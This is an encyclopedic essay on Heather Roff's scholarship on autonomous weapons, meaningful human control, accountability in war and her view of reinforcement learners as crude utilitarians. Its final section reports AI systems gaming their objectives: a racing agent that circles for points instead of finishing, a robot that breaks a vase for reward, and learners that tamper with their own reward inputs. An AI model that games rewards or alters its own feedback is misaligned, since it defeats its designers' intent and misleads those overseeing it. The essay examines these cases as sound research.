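# Heather Roff on autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and military AI ethics

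## Who Heather Roff is, and her first arguments against autonomous weapons (2011–2016)

Heather M. Roff is an American political theorist who writes on the ethics of military technology, especially autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets on their own. She received her doctorate in political science from the University of Colorado at Boulder in 2010. Her first book, *Global Justice, Kant and the Responsibility to Protect* (2013), applies Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy to humanitarian intervention, the use of force by outside states to stop atrocities.

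That book led her to robots. A standard objection to humanitarian intervention is that a government should not send its soldiers to die in somebody else's war. In a podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Roff recalled that she had just read *Wired for War*, Peter Singer's book on military robotics, and thought governments could send robots instead, since robots can't die. On reflection she thought this a terrible argument, because a government that sent robots would be telling the people under attack that they were not worth human lives. She repeated the point almost unchanged in her 2015 paper on self-defence.

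Roff's curriculum vitae shows that she moved closer to the institutions she wrote about over her career. She taught at the US Air Force Academy in spring 2011, then at the University of Waterloo in Canada (2011–2012) and the University of Denver (2012–2015), and held research posts at both Oxford and Arizona State University from 2015 to 2017. She then spent a year on the ethics team at the AI company DeepMind. In 2018 she joined the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much military research, while also holding a nonresident fellowship at the Brookings Institution. By the time of the podcast she was a senior research scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which advises the US Navy. In a farewell post on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva, Roff described herself as walking an often uncomfortable line between scholarship and advocacy.

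### The weapons, the law and the talks in Geneva

The usual definition comes from the US Defense Department, which in 2012 called a weapon system autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Under the same policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) used weapons already in service to show that the border between the two is less clear than it sounds. The AMRAAM air-to-air missile finds its target with its own radar after launch, yet few people call it autonomous, because the pilot chose what to shoot at. The Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a certain type of radar, arguably qualifies as autonomous, as do the guns that protect warships, which have an automatic mode for when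 missiles arrive faster than a crew can handle them.

When Roff began writing, offensive autonomous weapons were mostly hypothetical. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller named Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where armies had since attacked with weapons that have a fully autonomous mode. He also cited drones used by both sides in Ukraine, though a human normally supervises those missions.

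*Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may go to war, and *jus in bello* governs how anyone may fight once a war is on. The basic rule for fighting is distinction, which requires parties to tell civilians from combatants at all times and direct their operations only against military objectives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) traces this rule to Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Proportionality is part of both bodies of rules but means something different in each. During a war, a commander weighs the civilian harm expected from an attack against its military advantage. Before a war, a government weighs all the harm the war would do against the good of its just aim. Most of the early literature on autonomous weapons was about conduct during war, but Roff's most original paper of the period is about the decision to go to war.

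States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for banning or restricting particular weapons. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, described the session as the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013 that now has more than 200 member organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The coalition wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. A second meeting in April 2015 drew 88 countries. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, reported that they widely agreed that controlling these weapons mattered but could not agree on how to do it.

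Roff contributed to side events at the 2014 and 2016 meetings, and on 14 April 2015 she addressed the states as an invited expert in the session on technical issues. She and Elizabeth Quintana, of a British defence institute, were the first women to speak as experts on a lead-off panel there, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a ban, and its signatories included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The institute also gave Roff a $136,918 grant, which supported her later work on meaningful human control.

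### Who answers when a machine kills

Roff's chapter "Killing in War" (2013) is about who is responsible, and who is liable to be killed, when a machine does the fighting. Much of the answer depends on her view of the machines "as not simply weapons but a class of combatants", a phrase that the philosopher Nathan Wood later criticized in *The Problem with Killer Robots*.

Her argument about responsibility relies on command responsibility, the doctrine that makes officers answer for war crimes committed by their subordinates. In *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2011), Roff imagined a war in 2034 in which several "rogue" robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and the few friendly troops still present. She expected roboticists to say that the officer who gave the robots permission to act was responsible. But the doctrine requires that officers know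 what their subordinates are doing and have control over them. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so the officer who deploys it has neither knowledge nor control. She concluded that no commander is responsible, and that legal responsibility for crimes disappears from the battlefield. A court could hold the officer liable regardless of fault, but Roff thought this would wreck the doctrine.

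Treating the machine as a combatant also complicates the question of liability. On an influential view in just war theory, people become liable to be killed by being responsible for an unjust threat. A robot cannot be responsible for anything, and it has no life to defend, so it is unclear on whose behalf it would be killing in "self-defence". Roff gave a conference paper titled "Self-Defense Without a Self" in 2014, and her argument about defensive war relies partly on this puzzle.

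Wood objects that the classification is wrong. Present and near-future systems are weapons, however advanced, and the law on developing and using weapons differs from the law on how combatants must behave. If Wood is right, the commander's subordinate in the 2034 story is the operator or the programmer, and the robot is the weapon they used. Heller shows how far existing law could then reach. In the *Orić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not identify the individual perpetrators, provided they belonged to a group under the superior's control. A military commander is also liable for what he "should have known", so pleading ignorance becomes much harder after a first incident. Heller finds only one narrow gap, which arises when nobody can identify the responsible human and that human's group is outside every military or civilian chain of command.

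This refutes the claim that responsibility vanishes altogether, but it is less convincing on the first incident. Heller accepts that a commander may escape blame the first time, and replies that the same is true of a soldier's first crime. But the soldier can still be put on trial, whereas if a learning system does something that nobody intended or could reasonably have foreseen, there may be no one to try. Defenders can say that this already happens with ordinary weapons. Horowitz notes that no one was held personally accountable when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Simpson and Müller go further and argue that some lethal malfunctions could be permissible, given a defensible view about imposing risk on others. The disagreement is therefore about whether an unforeseen killing by a machine is more like a crime or an accident, and lawyers are still debating it.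 *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a direct reply to Heller, concentrates on mistakes in targeting.

### The strategic robot problem

In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), Roff turned from the aftermath of an attack to what comes before it. Much of the debate was about whether a robot could respect the immunity of noncombatants, as if targets simply appeared. She thought this ignored how armies generate targets.

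US joint doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. The commander first sets an end state and objectives. Staff officers then identify the forces, sites and equipment the enemy depends on, vet and rank these candidates, and draw up lists of targets and of things that nobody may strike. After they match weapons to targets, the commander approves the plan and assigns forces. Units carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results, which shape the next round.

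Under the law, whether an object is a target also depends on the military plan. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances of the time. No sensor can determine whether a bridge, for example, is a target. It may be the most valuable target in the region if the aim is to cut off enemy reinforcements, but it belongs on the restricted list if the commander's own tanks need to cross it.

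Searching for targets on someone else's list is therefore a fairly modest task, but a robot that drew up the list would have to judge what the campaign is trying to achieve and what is worth destroying for it. Roff argued that this ability is inherently strategic, and that handing it to a machine would undermine existing command and control and make the humans in the process redundant. She offered this as both a prudential and a moral reason for caution.

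An obvious reply to Roff is that nobody has to hand over the list. Horowitz divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms such as ships and aircraft, and operational systems that would plan battles. He saw no sign of operational systems, even in research, and found it hard to imagine militaries trusting algorithms with fundamental planning, though they might use them as supplementary sources of information. This was a sensible forecast about formal authority, but it doesn't refute Roff's conditional claim. Horowitz more or less endorses that claim when he writes that humans might stop feeling responsible for the casualties if an algorithm did the planning.

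The supplementary role is also where her problem now seems most real. Responsible Statecraft reports that a UN panel found that parties to Sudan's civil war have used AI to help with targeting, and that this sometimes contributed to attacks on civilians. Some of these attacks were "signature strikes", which pick targets by patterns of behaviour without confirming who the person is. An officer who approves a list drawn up by software keeps the formal authority, but how much of the strategic judgement the officer keeps depends on time, staffing and the habit of approving. Roff's starting point has lasted, and Merel Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) likewise puts military targeting practice at the core of any analysis of human control.

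In the 2014 article, Roff also sided with critics who doubted that machines could make the judgements that proportionality requires during a war. Heller's strong reply is that such critics compare the machine with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, without anger or fear, when decades of psychological research show that no such person exists. Wood cites a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General of troops deployed in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. Anyone who says that a machine could not make some judgement should also explain how well tired and frightened people make it.

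But this doesn't answer the strategic argument, which is about who holds authority. An algorithm that planned very well would displace the commander even more.

### A war of self-defence fought by machines

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2015), the boldest of her early papers, Roff argues that even a state with the clearest right to defend itself would act disproportionately if it went to war using autonomous weapons.

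The just war tradition sets six conditions for going to war: just cause, right intention, proper authority, last resort, probability of success and proportionality. Roff follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka on how to judge proportionality. Every foreseeable harm counts against a war, but only goods that belong to its just cause count in its favour. For example, causing a recession would count against a war, but ending one would not count in its favour. She also holds that the conditions depend on one another, so that if a war fails proportionality, it fails the others too.

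Roff imagines that State A threatens State D's territory or sovereignty without justification, and that D can respond only with autonomous weapons. She excludes human troops so that D cannot justify fighting by its soldiers' right to protect their own lives. In what she calls Scenario One, D either fights or capitulates, and fighting looks like an easy choice because the harm falls on the aggressor and D loses only machines.

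Her first argument against this concerns imminence. Defensive killing requires a grave and imminent threat to vital interests. An invasion ordinarily threatens the state, its soldiers and its people together, and the danger to human beings provides much of the justification for killing. If robots do the fighting for the defenders, the immediate damage is to property, and common law does not let people kill to protect property. This argument is not very persuasive, because the invaders are still trying to take the country the robots defend, and Roff herself acknowledges the reply that the threat to the state justifies the war.

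The argument that matters comes next. If the threat to the state justifies fighting, then D must also consider what happens if the machines fail and it has to send people. That is Scenario Two, a game with a second round, and the calculation has to cover both. She writes it as a sum over the stages of the war:

P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)], where a proportionate response requires P ≥ 0.

Here b(Tᵢ) stands for the relevant benefits at time Tᵢ and h(Tᵢ) for the harms. The later terms depend on the earlier choices because the enemy reacts to them. A government that looks only at the first round expects very little harm from the war. Roff thinks that choosing autonomous weapons in the first round adds two large harms to later rounds.

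One consequence is that peace becomes harder to achieve. Roff argues that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia bred animosity and helped terrorist groups recruit, and that adversaries described the drones as cowardly and disrespectful. Machines with no human behind them would strengthen that impression, even in a defensive war. Where hatred and distrust run high, wars last longer and tend to end in total defeat or surrender, which lowers D's chance of achieving its just aim. The other consequence is an arms race. Once one state fights this way, others will think they must be able to do the same, and war becomes easier to start. Roff concludes that D must be willing to put some of its own people in harm's way. She acknowledges that this sounds perverse, but answers that it does so only to someone who considers a single round of conflict.

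She calls her arguments conjectural and puts no numbers on the harms and benefits she weighs. That matters because her conclusion is strong. If D's war would be proportionate when fought by human soldiers, replacing them with machines removes those soldiers' deaths from the harms. For her conclusion to hold, the extra hatred and the arms race would always have to outweigh all the lives saved, plus any margin by which the war was already proportionate. The evidence on peace settlements also doesn't fit her argument well. One study she cites found that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in negotiation; civil wars have the poor record. Roff says in a footnote that the hatred in question resembles that of civil wars, but her example is one state invading another.

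Donovan Phillips's *The Automation of Authority* (2021) is the most direct reply to Roff. Against the argument that autonomous weapons make peace harder to achieve, Phillips says that any imbalance of numbers, position or technology breeds resentment, and that many modern wars are already so lopsided that these weapons might add little. That seems right, so Roff would need to show that the additional resentment is large. His reply on the arms race is weaker. He relies on the last-resort condition and on the idea that the states able to build such weapons are large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. Russia's Lancet drones, which Heller describes as able to strike a preselected target without human intervention, are evidence against that idea.

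Wood's later article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (2022), returns to the point where Roff's argument began. He proposes that states send autonomous weapons instead of troops to a victim of aggression, as a limited use of force that avoids a wider war. His main example is Ukraine, where NATO states supplied arms but would not risk fighting Russia directly. An invaded country could also place such weapons well inside its own border and announce in advance what they will attack, so that they work like a clearly marked minefield. There seems little reason for an invader to resent them much more than the minefield.

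Wood supports using robots for humanitarian intervention, an argument Roff had rejected. At least 500,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and outside powers stayed away largely because nineteen American servicemen had died in Somalia the year before. Robots might have removed that obstacle. Roff's worry about the message that sending robots would convey is reasonable, but staying away surely sent a worse one. Wood does not show, however, that machines of the time, or of today, could have protected civilians in a massacre carried out largely by their neighbours.

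Heller, who opposes most objections to autonomous weapons, finds the worry that they make war easier the most persuasive. He thinks it is almost certainly correct as a description, and even understated, because voters also turn against wars that kill many foreign civilians, and more precise weapons would weaken that restraint too. But he objects that the same argument would count against high-altitude bombing and sniper rifles, which also keep soldiers out of danger, and that a ban would make a country like Ukraine lose lives it could have saved. Roff's paper gives governments good reason to count the later rounds before they decide a war would do them little harm, but it does not establish that the total is always negative.

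### "Gendering a Warbot"

The last of the early papers appeared online in January 2016 in the *International Feminist Journal of Politics* and examines the consequences of giving autonomous weapons a gender. Roff had presented the work at Reed College the previous autumn under a subtitle about "policy fallout", so she was concerned with more than imagery. Years later, on the Carnegie Council podcast, she made a related complaint about commercial AI assistants, whose feminised voices she thinks reflect a wish for a subservient helper. This criticism is limited because the autonomous weapons in service are mostly missiles and gun mounts, with no human shape to read a gender into. It applies better to humanoid designs and the stories people tell about them, and scholars have continued to pursue it. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes a chapter on female-presenting autonomous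 weapons that starts from the *Maschinenmensch*, the robot woman in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*.

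## Meaningful human control and the survey of existing weapons (2015–2017)

When Roff addressed the states in Geneva in 2015, many of them were already using the phrase "meaningful human control", which she would spend the next two years trying to define. Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined it in 2013. He applied it to individual attacks and roughly outlined what it involved: enough information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. Article 36 added little detail after that, partly on purpose. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, Roff recalled that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a political concept, meant to get states to negotiate.

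Almost any government can accept the phrase "meaningful human control", which makes it useful to diplomats, but an engineer or an officer can't use it to decide whether a particular weapon is acceptable. Roff worked on that problem with Article 36, funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, the grant was for a conceptual framework for human control and a free dataset on semi-autonomous weapons that militaries already had or would soon have.

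### What the briefing paper asks for

Roff and Moyes presented the framework to delegates in April 2016, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control in any substantive sense. The second premise is more demanding because it rules out the easiest way to comply, which is to keep an operator in the chain without giving them what they need to judge the situation.

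They then ask what lets people control technology in general, and arrive at four elements:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The system behaves as expected within known limits and degrades safely when something breaks. Its operator can find out which goals and reasoning led to an action.
- **Accurate information.** The user understands the outcome sought, the technology, and the context in which it will operate.
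- **Timely action and intervention.** A person starts the process while the information is still relevant, and there is some way to intervene afterwards. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention can come from another system or process.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Identifiable people answer for what they started or failed to stop, and know beforehand that they will. The organisations that produced the system share in this.

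All four elements are matters of degree. Roff and Moyes say that where to set the threshold is a political choice, so the elements are better for comparing weapons than for judging whether each one passes.

The framework also covers control before, during and after a war. Before a war, control depends on design, procurement and training. Roff and Moyes hoped engineers would take some responsibility at this stage, as biologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, but doubted this would happen without outside pressure. During the fighting, a commander weighs what she expects a weapon to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, courts and armies hold people to account.

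Roff had changed her mind on that last subject and no longer classed the machines as combatants. She and Moyes wanted lawyers to treat them as tools, so that existing law would apply to whoever used them, with refinements such as strict liability if that proved insufficient. Roff compared them to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers, whose handlers can be at fault for failing to train or care for them. This is close to Wood's view and is the better position, but it leaves open who is responsible for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

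### Why control has to apply to each attack

The paper's central argument rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that the law applies to human beings and requires them to use their judgment in each attack. Humans must therefore have control at the lowest level at which somebody has to make a legal judgment. This is the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements. Commanders direct campaigns and wars at the operational and strategic levels, but a general who approves a campaign does not thereby control each strike in it. Roff and Moyes therefore hold that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and that a human must judge the legality of each attack.

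One could object that Article 57 also mentions people who plan, and that staffs well above the tactical level do most of the planning, as Roff had described in her 2014 article on targeting. But she and Moyes want control at the higher levels as well. They only deny that it can substitute for control lower down, because the more a commander approves at once, the less she knows about each place where force will land. This practical argument is more convincing than their inference about what the drafters intended, since in 1977 the drafters had little reason to consider weapons that might make decisions.

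An "attack" has no fixed size, which they admit is the weak point. One attack can include many uses of force against many objects, and the law doesn't specify how close together these must be or how long the attack may last.

In an invented example that is not from the paper, a commander has a munition that circles until it detects a certain type of air-defence radar, then dives on it. On Monday she releases it for ten minutes over a two-kilometre square, because a reconnaissance aircraft has just seen such a radar there in open fields. On Tuesday she releases an identical munition for six hours over a 100-kilometre square, because there are probably some radars of that type in the region. Tuesday's area is 2,500 times larger and the time is 36 times longer.

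The technology is equally reliable on both days, but its results are much less predictable on Tuesday because they depend on surroundings the commander hasn't seen. On Monday she knows what is next to the radar, but on Tuesday she knows only what type of object the munition will hit, and by the fifth hour the enemy may have parked one beside a clinic. Intervention hardly matters in a ten-minute flight, but over six hours she needs a way to call the munition off, and enemy jamming may cut the link. In an April 2016 interview with ASU News, Roff named areas with jammed communications as one of the places where autonomy is most useful to militaries. As for accountability, the same officer signs both orders, but on Tuesday she could truthfully say she had no idea the munition would strike near a clinic.

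So Monday's release does well on all four elements and Tuesday's does badly on most of them, although the munition falls in the same category both times under the Pentagon's definition. One strength of the framework is that it covers how people use a weapon as well as what the weapon is.

Suppose the commander releases twelve munitions. If that is twelve attacks, she must make twelve judgments. If she calls it a single attack on the enemy's air defences, her one order satisfies the rule. Roff and Moyes anticipated this argument and said that the requirement for human control should be used to resist it. Their answer is somewhat circular, because the requirement applies to each attack, and an attack is then whatever is small enough to meet the requirement. Defining an attack as the most force that one person can properly judge on the information available would avoid the circularity, and the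 twelve munitions would then be too many for one attack. But that definition depends on how much information is enough, which is one of the questions they leave to politics.

### What existing weapons can already do

Roff built the dataset because she was tired of hearing about the same two or three weapons in every discussion, which made it seem that there was nothing else to worry about. The International Committee of the Red Cross had also asked for more data in 2015. She used public information on weapons from the largest manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France, the five largest arms exporters. Most of the weapons were in service, and she marked those still in development.

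The project's poster, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, gives a total of 256 systems, while Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, gives 284. The poster also lists a percentage beside each country: 31 for the United States, 27 for Russia and 5 for each of the other three. These are almost certainly shares of world arms exports. They can't be shares of a dataset that covers just those five countries, because they add up to only 73.

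For each weapon Roff recorded whether it had certain capabilities, mostly as a 1 or a 0, and combined these into three indices. Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that the maximum is 1. In its simplest form:

index = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the weapon has capability i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that capability. Self-mobility covers moving, navigating, homing and staying deployed for long periods. Self-direction covers finding, identifying and ranking targets. Self-determination covers deciding to engage, sharing data automatically, planning, changing its own goals and learning.

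Conn reported that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but that few if any were capable of self-determination. Roff saw the main growth in communications and target identification, and expected militaries to give their systems more and vaguer tasks.

The news site Defense One drew a more dramatic conclusion. Its summary, quoted by Rosenzweig (2016) in *AI on the Battlefield*, said that the US military more commonly uses AI to replace human operators than to help them, though even the most advanced weapons were at the level of insects. The data fit the insect comparison reasonably well, but they don't support the claim about replacement as easily, because a list of capabilities doesn't show how crews use a weapon or what they did before they had it. The data also cover only the five largest exporters, which leaves out Israel, whose Harpy was one of the stock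 examples Roff wanted to get beyond.

The low scores for self-determination show that weapons rarely plan or learn, but not that militaries have few autonomous weapons. If the five components of self-determination counted equally, a weapon that decided for itself when to fire but lacked the other four would score only 0.2. If it also picked its own targets, it would be fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

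### The trouble with "semi-autonomous"

That definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human supervises it and can override it. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Under the 2012 version, senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous weapons went through the ordinary process.

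The label in turn depends on who "selects" the target, and Roff complained that nobody really knows what the word means. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked Conn. If selecting means detecting and locking on, even the AMRAAM is autonomous, but if it means deciding what type of thing to destroy, not even the Harpy qualifies.

Her survey strengthens this complaint. Manufacturers upgrade old weapons in stages, so a missile that entered service decades ago can gradually gain new targeting abilities. Roff concluded that autonomy is not a yes-or-no property. If a policy sorts weapons into two categories, an upgrade can move a weapon from one to the other. The definition is still in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision of the directive ordered in June 2026 will matter only if it updates the meaning of "autonomous weapon system".

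Weapons that nobody calls autonomous can also fail the briefing paper's tests. Popular Science's report on the survey, *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, discussed Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Buk is good at finding aircraft but less good at telling a military transport from an airliner, and whoever fired it may have misread the radar. If so, a human fired the missile and it worked, but the human had bad information. The four elements cover that failure, but the directive's two categories do not.

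In September 2016 Roff and Peter Singer, whose book had first drawn her to the subject, argued in *Wired* that the new president would need a policy on autonomous weapons. This mattered because a directive is only a department's own policy, and a later administration can abandon it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

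### Control, judgment and the loop

American diplomats had never liked the phrase "meaningful human control". At the April 2016 meeting, they said they preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). Article 36 was fairly flexible about the word "meaningful", and in *Evaluating human control* it referred to an obligation for "'meaningful' or 'appropriate' human control".

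Roff compared the two standards in a December 2016 paper supported by the Canadian defence department. She summed them up in 2024 as "essentially saying the same thing". Both the Pentagon's Law of War Manual and meaningful human control place the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons. American doctrine also distinguishes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised orders, from negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. On her account, both standards raise the question of who has the authority to use force and how much of that authority they may delegate.

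The original paper, subtitled "The Necessary Limits on Autonomous Weapons", sounds less conciliatory. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) summarised those limits. If humans must make the judgments that the law requires, deployment must be seriously restricted, and systems that learn are unacceptable because commanders can't know their likely effects. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban learning systems or require a fresh order before each attack. Meaningful human control and the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment are equivalent if one reads the law as Roff does, but a government that reads it more loosely can promise appropriate judgment without accepting any of her limits.

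Roff also says in her 2024 essay that meaningful human control means the processes and rules through which people govern the use of force, and that it never meant direct physical control of a weapon. Nobody has physical control of an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. She thinks that insisting on a human at the trigger can lead people to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon that would do less harm, and that talk of humans "in the loop" or "on the loop" just adds confusion.

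Most of this fits what she wrote in 2016. The briefing paper allows another system or process to intervene, which would be strange if a human had to approve every shot. Roff was also already criticizing the idea of "the loop" in an interview that November, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). She borrowed the "empty hangar problem" from the British defence ministry to argue that nobody will open a hangar and find that the aircraft has gone to war on its own. People always decide to use these systems, so there is always a human in some loop, whether the loop is the pull of a trigger or the entire targeting process. She preferred to ask what task the human is handing over, how broad it is, and how much the human knows beforehand.

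But in the same interview she said that if a weapon can go from attack to attack "without checking back with her", the commander has delegated her proportionality judgment to a machine, which is illegal and immoral. Her view therefore requires a human to be involved between attacks. Roff may not want to call that a human in the loop, but an engineer would have to build something very similar.

Roff's 2024 essay is softer on this. It says that if a weapon can comply with the law, the level of analysis "does not necessarily matter" in a legal review, whereas in 2016 she and Moyes had made the level of attack central to any legal judgment. She also imagines an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses threats, chooses a munition, fires and returns home, and says that it might or might not meet the standard. Under the 2016 rule, the aircraft could pass if the whole mission were a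 single attack, but it would need a new order to attack another threat forty kilometres further on. In April 2016 she also told ASU News that states that want to reserve the decision to kill for humans "cannot support" autonomous weapons. She is right that she and Moyes never required a human to fire every shot, but her later account makes their position sound more permissive than it was.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School and a spokesperson for the campaign, gave a stricter definition in the joint interview. In his view, control means that a human could call the system off if necessary, and it is meaningful only if that human knows enough to judge a target on grounds other than the system's having nominated it. The difference matters for a munition that is out of radio contact for six hours. Roff and Moyes's wording allows an automatic cut-off, such as a timer or a geographical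 boundary, but on Asaro's view a timer wouldn't be enough.

### The critics, and the UN drafts

Even two allies disagree about this, and others find the concept vague. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini try to make it more precise in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They want control strong enough for humans to catch failures, bear responsibility, and act as the moral agents in decisions about force. They would accept less control only where states agree that it still leaves humans able to do all three. This gives negotiators a default level of control and a procedure for exceptions, which Roff and Moyes did not provide. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) makes a related complaint about both phrases, arguing that humans can exert control in various ways and that no one can act on a policy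 until it carefully classifies them.

A more difficult objection is that an operator can have a reliable system, good data and an abort button, and still approve every suggestion on the screen. Roff and Moyes mention that over-confidence can bias people, and in the November interview Roff worried about commanders who trust a system to do things it can't. But their four elements mostly describe the machine, the information and the organisation around it. None of them measures whether the person is thinking, although their premise about the button is that a person who isn't thinking has no control. An army could meet all four on paper with officers who approve a target every few seconds.

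In 2024 Roff complained of "sliding goal posts" in discussions of meaningful human control and said that she had not seen the debate produce much clarity on any issue. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that the term is often considered vague, impractical and misunderstood, though states in the UN expert group invoke it regularly. In 2025 the group's chair circulated a draft text that called for context-appropriate human judgment and control.

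## Machine learning, moral agency and the "AI arms race" (2017–2020)

While Roff was working on meaningful human control, she was also learning how AI systems are built. A biography from those years, Aspen Ideas' *Heather Roff*, describes her as working on ethics projects for DeepMind. She later became a senior research scientist there, according to Government Executive. In the Carnegie Council podcast, she recalled that, as a social scientist with training in methodology, she was "appalled at the lack of rigor" in where people in the field got their data.

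### Reinforcement learners as utilitarians

DeepMind was best known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that anyone who builds such a system has built a crude utilitarian, usually without meaning to. If so, we should be able to predict how the system will go wrong from the old objections to utilitarianism. The paper is an unfinished draft with several blank footnotes, but it is her most ambitious writing on AI outside weapons.

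The learner tries to maximise its expected sum of discounted rewards. Roff describes this in words; in symbols it is roughly

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The r's are the rewards at each step after the learner starts in situation s. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over everything that might happen. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step is worth 8.1 at the start. The learner's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest V.

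Roff matches each part to something in the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain. Reward corresponds to pleasure, an immediate signal that isn't moral in itself but indicates whether the agent is doing well. Value, the long-run total in the formula, corresponds to the overall good by which a utilitarian judges an act. The policy corresponds to the utilitarian's procedure for choosing the right act in a given situation. The averaging corresponds to judging acts by their foreseeable consequences, as many utilitarians do because nobody can know the actual ones.

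Some utilitarians would say that people should instead follow the rules that do the most good when everybody keeps them. Roff accepts a standard objection that when breaking a rule would clearly do more good, the rule-follower must either break it, and so judge act by act, or obey it out of "rule worship". She thinks a reinforcement learner is in the cruder position of judging act by act from the start, because maximising is its goal and not a by-product of some other principle. She therefore calls it a hedonistic act utilitarian.

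She then discusses a list of AI safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. One is the problem of side effects, in which an objective that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the others.

In an example that is not Roff's, a robot must carry a parcel across a room. The direct route takes four steps and knocks over a vase on the second, while a detour takes six steps and breaks nothing. Delivery earns 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and the detour 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, so the robot breaks the vase. A designer who notices might subtract 1 for a broken vase, but that only lowers the direct route's value to 6.39. Subtracting 2 lowers it to 5.49, and the robot takes the detour. If someone then doubles the delivery reward to 20 because deliveries are urgent, the direct route is worth 12.78 and the detour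 11.81, so the robot breaks the vase again.

Roff argues that rights have a similar weakness when they rest on general utility, as John Stuart Mill thought they did. They can't act as "trumps" because they depend on what most people happen to feel strongly about. She thinks the learning robot is even worse off than Mill's utilitarian, who has sympathy, an education and other people to remind her of what she has left out. The robot has only its reward, which wouldn't include a cat asleep behind the vase.

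Reward hacking, or gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, follows more directly. Bentham thought the game of pushpin as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Likewise, maximising reward does not favour the designer's way of earning it over any other, and only someone with a different goal would call another way a hack. Roff gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*. OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points. The agent found a spot where it could score indefinitely by going round in circles, and never finished the race.

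A learner might also tamper with the reward signal itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give anyone who plugged in the best experiences possible. He expected his readers to refuse, which would show that pleasure isn't all that matters. A consistent hedonist would have to plug in, so Roff was not surprised that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had found that reinforcement learners would alter their own inputs if they could, by putting themselves in what they called a "delusion box".

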